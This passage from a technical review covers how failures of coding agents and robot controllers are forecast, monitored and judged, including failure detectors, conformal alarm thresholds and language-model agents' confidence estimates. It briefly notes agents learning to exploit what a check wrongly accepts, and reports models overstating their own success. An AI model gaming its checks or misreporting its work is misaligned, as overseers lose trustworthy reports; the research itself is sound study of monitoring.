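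Continuing within a run helped more than starting again. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 45 of the 72 sample tasks in at least one of three runs, compared with 44 in its best single run. Attempts at the same task weren't independent, so the 89% calculated earlier for ten tries would be far too high here.

The best argument for predicting failure in advance is the cost of all this persistence. Failed runs accounted for about $78,000 of the evaluation's $126,000 cost. Almost $30,000 went to the 59 tasks that no model solved, and a good forecast could have saved much of that. Still, a failed proof attempt harms nobody, so for this kind of work the choice is between wasting money on failed attempts and missing theorems that an attempt would have proved.

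### Robots and the last camera image

A robot has no compiler to check its work, so researchers train a success classifier, a program that looks at the scene after an attempt and labels the attempt a success or a failure. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built one into a system that tests robot controllers day and night without a person present. For each scene, they collected about 1,000 images in less than ten minutes and used them to train an existing vision-language model to answer a simple question, such as whether the drawer is open. They used a classifier only if its accuracy was above 95%, and otherwise retrained it on its mistakes. After two months of use, its accuracy was 96%.

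The comparison between the system and evaluations run by people covered six controllers and five tasks, with 50 trials for each combination. The two sets of success rates had an average correlation of 0.942. Adding up the published counts gives 408 successes in 1,500 trials for the automatic system and 379 for people. The automatic count was higher in ten of the 30 combinations and lower in two. The biggest gap was in folding a cloth, where the system counted 12 successes for one controller and people counted 3.

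The correlation describes the whole system, including how it resets the scene between trials. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 trials of putting a toy eggplant in a sink and found three failures that the system had counted as successes, which they traced to failed resets. If the eggplant is already in the sink when the robot starts, the last image looks like a success whatever the robot does. Checking the final state therefore has to be combined with checking the starting state.

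Classifying outcomes for one drawer under constant lighting is easy. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 finished attempts from 14 sources, with many different robots and tasks. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Models did well when success depended on which object had moved and badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. On assembly tasks of that kind, none scored above 0.60. Five of the models had been trained specifically to detect robot failures, and each did worse than the general model it came from, though some only slightly.

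Special training helps on familiar robots. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a judge on 52,598 recorded attempts, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on new attempts by one type of arm. On unfamiliar laboratories and robots it reached 0.890, slightly below the same model's 0.900 before the training. The high accuracy in AutoEval therefore supports checking afterwards mainly where someone has collected examples and measured the errors.

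The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning from one of the best models and found that it often flagged a doubtful detail but still labeled the attempt a success. In one case, some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera but on the table from two others, and the model concluded that the robot had them. A judge can also err in the other direction. The judge in *OSCAR* (2026), which was instructed to accept only fully completed tasks, agreed with people on 78 of 100 clips, and most of its errors were missed successes. When a system decides whether to accept finished work, rejecting a success is usually less harmful than accepting a failure.

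### Testing the result instead of rereading it

The cost of accepting failures is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that succeed, $a$ the share of successes that a check accepts and $b$ the share of failures that it accepts. Then the share of accepted results that are really correct is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

If an agent succeeds 20% of the time and a check accepts 90% of its successes, the share of accepted results that are correct depends on $b$, the fraction of failures the check accepts. That share is 100% when $b$ is zero, 69% when $b$ is 10%, and 36% when $b$ is 40%. Retrying until a result passes makes $b$ even more important. If $b$ is 10% and the check's errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of ten wrong results in a row is 65%.

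Training an agent to satisfy the check can raise $b$, because the agent may learn to produce whatever the check wrongly accepts. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checks which are accurate, easy to run and reliable under such training exist today only where formal rules settle the answer, as with proof kernels, running programs and the rules of games. Human raters and language-model judges fail under enough of this training. Running programs may not fully belong on that list, since tests cover only the behaviour their writers thought of. Lean has a similar limit, because it can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is the one somebody wanted.

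The case for judging afterwards therefore depends on a check that could expose a failure the agent hasn't noticed. Rereading the work often won't expose it, because a plausible mistake may look just as plausible the second time. The judge that gave the failed dark-mode patch an 82% chance of working had read the code but couldn't run it. A real test would have been to start the browser with the new policy and look at the page. To check a peg in a hole, an agent might pull it gently or read a force sensor. Four of the sources in FailBench had recorded force or sound, but the models judged only from images and the instruction.

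## The case for watching during the attempt: failure detectors for robots

A robot's mistakes take effect at once, unlike those in an untested patch, so a check after the attempt may find a dish already broken. A forecast may not have helped either, because many failures begin with something that happens during the run. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows one controller failing in different ways at the simple task of putting a square part on a peg. In some runs the part slipped out of the gripper, either early or late, and in others the robot left it tilted on the peg or never picked it up. These runs probably looked much alike before the arm moved. A detector that watches the run can register a slip when it happens, so a person can stop the arm or take over before the robot does more damage.

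A language-model agent can state its confidence at each step, but most robot controllers output only movements. Researchers therefore attach a separate failure detector but disagree about what it should monitor.

### Unfamiliar views and scattered plans

Römer and colleagues' detector, FIPER, learns only from successful runs, because making a robot fail on purpose can damage it and nobody can list all the ways it might fail. FIPER looks for camera views unlike those in successful runs, and for large differences among the movements the controller might make next.

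To measure unfamiliarity, it uses a technique called random network distillation. Two small neural networks receive the same input, the controller's own numerical summary of what the robot observes. One network, $g$, has random weights that never change, so its output is meaningless but repeatable. The researchers train the other, $f_\theta$, to reproduce that output on data from successful runs. It learns to do this for inputs like those in its training data and usually does worse on others, so the gap between the two outputs measures how unfamiliar the observations $O_t$ at time $t$ are:

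$$s(O_t) = \lVert f_\theta(O_t) - g(O_t) \rVert_2$$

A controller can often cope with a single odd view, so FIPER adds up the scores over a sliding window of recent steps.

The other measure is action-chunk entropy. The controllers in the study generate plans partly at random, so the same view can lead to different plans. At each decision, FIPER samples a batch of plans, each a short series of future movements. For each future moment, it sorts the proposed positions into bins and estimates their entropy, which is low when the proposals fall into a few bins and high when they spread over many. The score is the sum of these entropies over the plan.

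Variance, a simpler measure of disagreement, can be misleading. Suppose half the plans take the gripper 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half take it 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 square centimetres, although either route would work. Now suppose the plans are spread evenly over eight positions, 2 cm apart, from 7 cm left to 7 cm right. The variance is only 21 square centimetres, but many of these plans may hit the obstacle. Entropy ranks the two cases correctly, at 1 bit for the first and 3 bits for the second.

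FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are above their thresholds at once. An unfamiliar view doesn't always disrupt the controller, and the controller's plans can vary widely for a moment in a run that succeeds. With one type of threshold, this rule caught 72% of failures and gave false alarms on 16% of successes. When Römer and colleagues let either score trigger the alarm, it caught 98% of failures but gave false alarms on 82% of successes.

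Xu and colleagues' detector, FAIL-Detect, is also trained without examples of failure, but its best-performing score uses only observations. A network learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise that follows a bell curve. Unfamiliar observations tend to land far from the centre of the curve, and that distance is the failure score. Römer and colleagues argue that such a score can miss warning signs in the planned movements. In their tests on five tasks, the FAIL-Detect score averaged 69% balanced accuracy, compared with 78% for FIPER.

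### Learning from failed runs

*SAFE* trains its detector on failures as well as successes. The detector reads the internal activity of a vision-language-action model, taken from the last layer before the model turns it into movements. *SAFE* plots this activity for one such model on ten simulated household tasks, and the points from failing runs gather in one region, whatever the task. In one run, the robot dropped a pot halfway through. The points stayed outside the region while the run was going well and moved into it after the drop.

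They built two versions of the detector. One is a small network $g$ that looks at the activity $e_\tau$ at each step separately. A function $\sigma$ squeezes the network's output to between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

Training pushes this total up in failed runs and down in successful ones. The other version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps, and gives a single score between 0 and 1. Both add less than a millisecond per step. Sampling many plans, as FIPER does, adds more time with large controllers. Sampling ten plans instead of one made two controllers take 1.5 and 2.2 times as long.

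SAFE needs only one label per run for training, success or failure. This saves a lot of labeling work, but it means every step of a failed run counts as a failure, including a good grasp before the robot drops the object. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same labels but trains the detector so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful run by a set margin. Within each failed run, the training also finds the sharpest rise in the score and pushes the average after that point above the average before it. On unfamiliar tasks with a real arm, this detector's balanced accuracy was 91% on one set of tasks and 97% on another, compared with 80% and 88% for the better version of SAFE.

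A detector trained on failures can also learn to recognize them by an irrelevant clue. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, a run ends when the robot succeeds, while a failing robot continues until time runs out. The length of a run would therefore be enough to identify every failure. To remove this clue, SAFE compared all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

### Changes of plan and lack of progress

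*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that combines two detectors for different kinds of failure. Sentinel first appeared in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*.

One detector, STAC, detects erratic behaviour by comparing a robot's successive plans. Many controllers plan further ahead than they act, so these plans overlap. If a controller plans 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans again, the last eight movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. If the old plan passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the robot may drive into it. Because single plans differ by chance, STAC samples many at each decision and measures the statistical distance between the overlapping parts of consecutive sets. The failure score is the sum of these distances since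 the start of the run.

A robot can also fail while its planned actions stay consistent, by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. To detect these failures, Sentinel gives a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and has it judge whether the robot is failing. The model, GPT-4o in most of the tests, took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia argues that this is acceptable because a robot that is merely making no progress rarely needs an immediate response. The video is essential, because when GPT-4o was given only a single image in a simulated box-closing task, it classified every successful run as a failure.

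Sentinel raises an alarm when either detector does. In simulated tests where most failures came from a lack of progress, STAC alone caught 44% of them and the two detectors together caught 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms. Agia also tested the monitor on a real mobile robot pushing a chair, with ten successful and ten failed runs. STAC caught eight of the failures, GPT-4o caught nine, and together they caught all ten, with one false alarm.

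It makes sense for Sentinel to raise an alarm when either detector fires, because the two detect different failures and requiring both would miss most of them. FIPER's two scores tend to rise together in the same failures, and each alone gives too many false alarms, so it makes sense to require both.

STAC keeps a running total of its scores. Römer and colleagues found that scores added up over a whole run detect failures mostly because failed runs last longer, which makes the alarms late. FIPER uses a sliding window for this reason.

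### Deriving the alarm threshold

All these detectors produce a score and need a threshold above which they raise an alarm. Researchers usually set it with conformal prediction, which uses the scores of past runs to limit the rate of false alarms without assuming anything about the shape of the scores' distribution.

Suppose researchers record $M$ successful runs and note the highest score in each. They then want a threshold for a new run. Assume that the new run will also succeed and that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the $M+1$ runs is equally likely. The new run's highest score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $M+1$ values, leaving ties aside. If the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of the recorded values, the new run exceeds it only by taking one of the top $M+1-k$ ranks. So

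$$P(\text{false alarm on a successful run}) = \frac{M+1-k}{M+1}.$$

To keep this at or below a chosen rate $\delta$, the researchers take the smallest whole number $k$ that is at least $(M+1)(1-\delta)$.

For example, suppose the highest scores in nine successful runs were 0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.30, 0.31, 0.35, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.62. For a false-alarm rate of 20%, $k$ is 8 and the threshold is 0.44. A new successful run exceeds it with probability 2/10. For 10%, $k$ is 9 and the threshold rises to 0.62. Nine runs are too few for 5%, because $k$ would have to be 10. A rate of 5% takes at least 19 runs, which is a lot for a real robot. Agia calibrated the chair detector on ten runs with a nominal rate of 5%, but by this argument ten runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in eleven.

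Scores often start low and change during a run, so a constant threshold can be too lenient early on. FAIL-Detect and SAFE use a threshold that varies with time: the average score of successful runs at that moment plus a margin. They set the margin so that the whole score curve of a new successful run stays below the threshold with probability $1-\delta$. The margin has to account for the whole curve because a 5% false-alarm rate at each of 20 independent moments would give a $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of at least one false alarm.

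The bound also holds for FIPER's rule, which raises an alarm only when both scores are too high and so can't raise more false alarms than either score would alone. If either score could trigger an alarm by itself, the false-alarm rate could be as high as the sum of the two separate rates.

This calculation uses only successful runs, so it doesn't limit the number of missed failures. A detector that output random numbers would meet the same bound and catch only about $\delta$ of the failures. To limit misses the same way, researchers would also need to calibrate on failed runs, as Agia points out, and future failures would have to resemble those runs.

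### When conditions change

Even the bound on false alarms holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. Römer and colleagues deliberately included changes in FIPER's tests, such as different block sizes and a chair in a new position. They averaged results over nominal rates from 1% to 10%, with a mean of 5.5%. Even with the type of threshold that carries the guarantee, false alarms occurred on 16% of successful runs. *SAFE* calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on unfamiliar ones, and false alarms exceeded the nominal rate in three of five settings.

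In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare a SAFE-style detector for such changes. They place a soft toy or a marker pen near the target object, change the background or reword the instruction, then run the controller again. They include these altered runs in both the training and calibration data, then test the detector under stronger changes, such as new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

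The F1 score is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. The method improved the average F1 over nine false-alarm settings for all four combinations of controller and test environment. On a real robot, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81 with one controller and from 0.41 to 0.54 with the other. For the second controller, an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. A constant alarm gets a high F1 when failures are common, and nobody would want one in practice, but 0.54 still leaves a lot of room for improvement.

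Rajaprakash and colleagues also report an area under a curve, but under their calculation a constant alarm scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5. Their figures therefore can't be compared with the AUROC values for other detectors. They acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may fail under changes unlike those they prepared for.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

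The better version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 78.0 out of 100 on unfamiliar simulated tasks. The best competing method, which scored 73.9, needs no trained network. It measures whether the controller's current activity is closer to stored examples of failure or of success. Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in the activity itself, and SAFE's training adds a little.

On a real robot arm, the same version of SAFE scored 86.8 on familiar tasks but only 64.2 on unfamiliar ones. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. The test design may also have contributed, because each real task had 30 successes and 30 failures, so recognising a hard task gave the detector no advantage. The simulated tasks had different success rates. But the test design can't explain the whole gap, because SAFE scored 84.8 in a simulated setting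 with only one unfamiliar task per robot.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, try to make such a detector's alarms understandable. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the controller's activity as a long list of numbers called features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Many features track one nameable thing, such as whether the gripper is near the bowl. The detector uses only the named features and reports which ones contributed most to an alarm. If the feature for closing the gripper were active while the one for being near the bowl was not, the detector would report that the controller had commanded the gripper to close too early.

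This detector did about as well as one that used all of the controller's activity. On four simulated tasks with one controller, it caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 3% of successes, while the other detector caught 95% and raised false alarms on 6%. Its explanations were much less reliable. A language model turned the reports into short written diagnoses, and for another controller only 15 of 48 named the right type of failure.

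Even a fairly accurate detector can interrupt many good runs if the robot usually succeeds. The FIPER variant with the earliest useful warnings caught 91% of failures but gave false alarms on 35% of successes. If these rates held for a robot that succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, the detector would catch about 18 of the 20 failures and interrupt 28 runs that would have succeeded. With the guaranteed type of threshold, it would catch about 14 failures and interrupt 13 would-be successes. The extra false alarms may be worth it near people or fragile objects, but probably not in a warehouse where a dropped box delays work by a few seconds.

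### Do the alarms come in time?

The main objection to these detectors is that many alarms come only once the mistake is obvious. Römer et al. and Park et al. both criticize monitors that use vision-language models for this. These monitors are also slow. In Park et al.'s test, one took 2.3 seconds per step, while their own detector took a thousandth of a second and was more accurate.

The earliest useful FIPER variant raised the alarm, for the failures it caught, an average of 30% of the way through the time allowed for the task. With the guaranteed type of threshold, the average was 47%. A robot can make a mistake in the first few seconds, so neither figure shows whether the alarm came before the mistake.

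*SAFE* compared its alarms with the judgment of a person who watched recordings of the failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. Many of the alarms came before these marks, and with one controller in simulation, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. But the person marked a frozen robot only after it had been stuck for a few seconds, so an alarm before the mark may still have followed a visible problem. In two examples from the real arm, one alarm came after the controller had frozen and the other after an object had slipped from the gripper.

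An alarm at the first step comes before the robot could have dropped a pot, so it is effectively a forecast, perhaps based on an awkward starting position or a task that the controller usually fails. Such an alarm may be very useful, but it isn't evidence that the detector can foresee a slip.

Detectors are usually less accurate early in a run. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on unfamiliar simulated tasks, with the whole run and with only the first half. Five had a lower AUROC with only the first half. The paper's own method fell from 0.82 to 0.69, and the LSTM version of SAFE fell from 0.73 to 0.58, though a rerun did not reproduce the SAFE scores. Some of the accuracy reported for whole runs therefore comes from evidence that arrives too late for an early warning.

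Ahmed and colleagues see late alarms partly as a good sign. With one controller, only 7% to 21% of the alarms from a variant of their detector came before the failure began, which they take to mean the variant responds to the failure itself and not to incidental differences between runs. On four simulated tasks with another controller, their main detector's alarms came a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the detector that used all the activity. On a real robot putting a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot, the best variant caught eight of 11 failures, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. Since the operator usually stopped it about two seconds after a failure began, the alarms came at roughly the moment of failure.

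Whether that is soon enough depends on what happens next. If a gripper misses an object and the arm carries on with the placing motion, an alarm after the miss saves time and lets the robot try again. If the robot drops a glass, most of the harm is already done, and the alarm can only keep the robot from driving over the pieces. So the objection is right about sudden, irreversible accidents, but much weaker for failures that develop over several seconds or get worse if the robot continues. The timing figures can't show how much damage the alarms would prevent. In SAFE's comparison with the human marks, for example, nobody intervened during the runs.

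### Letting surprise trigger a new forecast

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, combine forecasting with monitoring. Before starting a task, their agent makes a forecast from simulated runs and stores the observations it expects at each step. During the task, it compares these with what it actually observes and makes a new forecast only if something is surprising. This addresses a problem in the researchers' earlier work, where forecasts went out of date, without repeating a computationally demanding simulation at every step.

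They measure surprise with an index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed:

$$SI(e) = \sum_{x:\,p(x)<p(e)} p(x)$$

Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.70 to seeing no craters, 0.20 to seeing one, 0.07 to two and 0.03 to three. If it sees one crater, the less likely outcomes are two and three, so the index is their combined probability, 0.10. If it sees two, only three is less likely, and the index is 0.03. The researchers set the limit at 0.05, so only the second observation would trigger a new simulation from the agent's current position.

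In their test, an agent on a simulated map had to deliver cargo to one of three destinations. Hitting too many craters broke it, and dust made its movements less predictable. It headed for the destination with the best forecast and could change course when it made a new forecast. The researchers ran 100 delivery attempts for each method. When the obstacles stayed put, a single forecast at the start did as well as the triggered forecasts, and both beat choosing a destination at random. When the researchers moved the obstacles after ten steps without updating the agent's map, the triggered forecasts led to significantly more successful deliveries than a single forecast or a random choice.

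In this setting, the agent could see ten squares in every direction, so it could notice a new crater and turn away before reaching it. False alarms also do little harm here. A false alarm from SAFE or FIPER might stop a robot that was doing fine, but this agent only runs another simulation, which may well confirm the original plan.

The result depends on a very good model, though. Conlon and colleagues' agent simulated its world with an exact copy of the world's rules, and only the unexpected obstacles were missing from the model. A robot hand has no comparable model of how a wet glass will behave, and the first surprising observation may be the slip itself. Surprise also can't reveal a danger that looks normal, such as the hidden ambush in Israelsen and colleagues' doughnut-truck example.

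## Do language-model agents judge better before or after the attempt?

Researchers can compare a language model's estimates of its chance of success before, during and after a task. In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues reported that coding agents' estimates tended to be better before the attempt than after it. This is surprising because a judge with the finished work also has all the information it had before the work began. However, the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, and experiments with other designs partly contradict it.

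### One hundred coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real programming problems. The average task requires changing 107 lines across four files, and a run can take about 15 minutes. GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the agent started, after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps, and after it finished the patch.

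| Model | Measure | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| | Mean estimate | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| | Mean estimate | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AUROC | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| | Mean estimate | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |

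For all three models, the forecast ranked successes above failures slightly better than the review of the finished patch did, but no single difference is statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals are wide. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, it is 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after.

Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three differences point the same way. This is weak evidence, since three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The models also attempted the same 100 tasks, so their results aren't independent. Gemini 3 Pro adds almost nothing to the comparison, because its forecasts average 99%, which leaves hardly any room to rank one task above another.

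The advantage of forecasting, if it exists, is also limited to ranking. After the attempt, overconfidence fell from 77 to 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and from 37 to 34 for Claude Opus 4.5, but rose from 35 to 39 for GPT-5.2 Codex. Both kinds of estimate were poor as probabilities. The Brier scores before and after were 0.33 and 0.40 for GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.34 and 0.36 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.77 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro. Using each model's overall success rate as the estimate for every task would have given better scores of 0.23, 0.20 and 0.17, respectively.

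The judges often lost confidence during the attempt, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Confidence fell in 71% of GPT-5.2 Codex's attempts and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's. To serve as an early warning, it would have to fall further on attempts that were going to fail, but Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 46 points on the successes and 38 on the failures. Gemini 3 Pro is the exception in the table, with an AUROC of 0.64 from the halfway point, but the paper gives no confidence intervals for the estimates made during the attempt.

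The last two columns differ widely for Claude Opus 4.5. A judge that had seen three quarters of the agent's steps put the probability of success at 17% on average, while a judge that saw the finished patch but not the steps put it at 61%. Neither judge could tell successes from failures much better than chance.

### Why a finished patch might mislead

A judge can always ignore extra information, so an ideal judge would never rank tasks worse after the attempt than before it. If the models really did get worse, they must have used the patch badly. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the patch anchored them. Before the attempt, the judge has to consider what makes the task hard, but once it sees tidy code, it may only check that the code looks reasonable.

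Their example is the qutebrowser dark-mode task. Its forecast was 45%, which was low for an experiment in which every model's average forecast was at least 64%. The forecaster had doubted that the agent could find the exact name of a Chromium setting. The reviewer couldn't look the name up either, and a wrong name would look as tidy in the code as the right one. It gave the failed patch 82%. Its explanation lists things the patch contained, such as a new value for the policy and a check for Qt 6.6, and concludes that the logic seems sound.

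The example shows how anchoring could work, but it doesn't establish how often it happens. In another case from the same paper, the agent had to add a missing method. The estimated chance of success rose from 72% before the attempt to 78% during it and 92% after it. That patch failed too, so the forecast was already wrong before the confidence rose.

Task difficulty may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. Each model attempted each task once, so a judge could reach an AUROC of 0.62 just by recognising hard tasks. A reviewer focused on the details of a patch may give less weight to the task's difficulty, even though difficulty was the more useful clue. With one attempt per task, the experiment can't show whether reviewers are good at telling a correct patch from a faulty one for the same task, which a forecaster couldn't do at all.

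Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the reviewers simply favoured their own model's work. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2 Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini 3 Pro's 51%. Gemini 3 Pro also gave GPT-5.2 Codex's patches the higher estimate, 91% against 72% for its own. The estimates were too high in every combination, so favouritism can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

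Two features of the design limit what we can learn from it about judgement after the attempt. The reviewer had no record of the work, so it didn't know which commands had failed or what the agent had tried and abandoned. It also couldn't run anything. The researchers imposed this rule to keep judges from seeing test results, but it removed the kind of evidence that made the Lean agents' final reports so accurate. The experiment therefore compares forecasting only with a review based on reading, not with one that includes testing.

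### Asking for bugs

The researchers also tried a second prompt for the reviewer. The standard prompt presented the patch and asked for the chance that it was correct. The second, bug-finding prompt told the reviewer to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before estimating that chance.

One task was to make a missing identifier appear in the search results of Open Library, an online book catalogue. The patch added one line to the list of fields the program fetches, and it failed. The standard reviewer had noted that the line matched its neighbours and given the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field before it reached the user, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

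Bug-finding reduced overconfidence from 39 points to 26 for GPT-5.2 Codex, from 34 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 55 to 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. The bug-finding reviewer also cost more than twice as much as the standard reviewer, averaging $0.52 and 23.4 steps per task compared with $0.23 and 12.7 steps.

Since the standard estimates were far too high, any prompt that makes a reviewer gloomier will improve its calibration. To find out whether the search for bugs did more than that, Kaddour and colleagues compared it with Platt scaling, a cheap form of recalibration that passes every estimate through the same S-shaped curve:

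$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Here $s$ is the original estimate, $q$ is the corrected one, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to past outcomes. With $a = 1.5$ and $b = -1.7$, for example, an estimate of 0.9 becomes 0.41 and an estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.28. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the estimates stays the same, so the AUROC does too.

For GPT-5.2 Codex, recalibrating the standard reviews worked better than prompting the model to find bugs. The bug-finding prompt lowered its estimates by nearly the same amount for successful patches (11 points) as for failed ones (12 points). Recalibration took almost no extra work and reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding reviews. The recalibrated estimates are still not very useful, because a reviewer with an AUROC of 0.58 can barely distinguish successful patches from failed ones. Most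 of its estimates will therefore be close to the overall success rate of 35%.

With the other two models, the search for bugs seems to have produced new information. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its estimates by 18 and 5 points, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57. Recalibrating the standard reviews could not have raised AUROC. But these differences aren't statistically significant either (p = 0.09 and p = 0.18). And for Claude Opus 4.5, the review with the bug search was more expensive but only matched the forecast's AUROC of 0.64.

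Combining forecasts and reviews may also help. Using the higher of the forecast and standard review estimates gave an AUROC of 0.68 for GPT-5.2 Codex and 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.5, the best in the experiment for each model. This increased overconfidence, but recalibration could correct that. The researchers tried several combinations on only 100 tasks, so the best result may be partly due to luck.

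### Agents that judge their own work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked the agents doing the work to predict their own success. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families first read 1,140 short Python problems from BigCodeBench and estimated their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. They then tried to solve the problems in separate sessions.

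The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model that worked out the whole solution before giving its estimate would have been judging after the attempt. The prompt warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the problems better than chance. More capable models weren't generally better at predicting their own success. The Claude models were an exception: each more capable one was less overconfident than the last, and their ranking, measured by AUROC, tended to improve. Most of them still ranked problems less well than several Llama and GPT models.

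Another of their experiments tested ten models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier benchmark than SWE-bench Pro. On each task, the agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a Python script. After each call, it estimated the chance that it would eventually solve the task. After submitting its solution, it reflected on the work and gave a final estimate. The researchers told the agent that they were assessing the accuracy of its estimates, not its success at the tasks.

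Barkan and colleagues found that the AUROC of the agents' estimates was significantly higher after the attempt than at the first step for only four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. They had expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about each task. GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, was the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially. Models that reasoned before acting judged themselves no better than the others.

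The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and their AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Barkan and colleagues traced this change to how fast the models' confidence rose. Confidence rose quickly on tasks a model would go on to solve, which at first separated them from the tasks it would fail. It rose more slowly on the tasks the model would fail, but by the later steps it had closed much of the gap. Several Sonnet models recovered some of the loss in AUROC when they reflected on the submitted solution.

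### Why the two experiments differ

Both papers found overconfidence at every stage, except for Claude Opus 4.5 at the 75% mark. Extra evidence often failed to improve the ranking in both papers. But Barkan and colleagues found four models that improved by waiting until the end, while Kaddour and colleagues found none. Several differences in study design could explain this.

| | Kaddour and colleagues, February 2026 | Barkan and colleagues, December 2025 |
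|---|---|---|
| Judge | New copy of the model | The agent itself, in the same session |
| First estimate | Before any work | After the first tool call |
| Evidence for the last estimate | The request, the project and the patch | The same, plus the record of the work |
| Running code | Forbidden to the judge | Allowed while working |
| Tasks | 100 | 499 |

The most likely reason is that Barkan's agents had run commands and seen the results. An agent that has seen its own test fail has good reason to doubt its patch, while someone who only reads the patch has to find the fault without that evidence. This can't be the whole explanation, because the six models that didn't improve significantly could also run commands and see the results. The number of tasks also matters, since a moderate gain can be statistically significant with 499 tasks but not with 100.

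In Kaddour's experiment, an outside judge's confidence fell as it followed Claude Opus 4.5's work, while in Barkan's, the confidence of Claude Sonnet agents rose as they worked. An outside judge may rate a job as unfinished when the agent doing it would rate its plan as nearly complete. An agent that reports a number after every call also has access to its earlier numbers, which may make it less likely to change its estimate sharply. But the models and tasks also differed, and neither team varied these factors one at a time.

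### When waiting helps a great deal

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) reported a much clearer advantage for judging at the end. The study used five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6. Most of the tasks were research questions that an agent answers by searching the web, and each model tried every question eight times. As in Barkan's experiment, the agent stated its confidence at each step.

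At the last step, the AUROC of this stated confidence averaged 0.85. It was no higher than 0.60 halfway through, and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. The agents were still badly overconfident. Their average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only about 31% of the attempts succeeded.

Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to how agents search. In one run, the agent was asked about a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It was 70% confident when it started by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors. Its confidence fell to 55% as it changed direction twice, then rose to 95% once it had found and checked the right man. Its early confidence ratings were for lines of search that it later dropped, so they contained little information about the outcome. Across all runs, confidence became more closely related to success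 only after the last change of direction.

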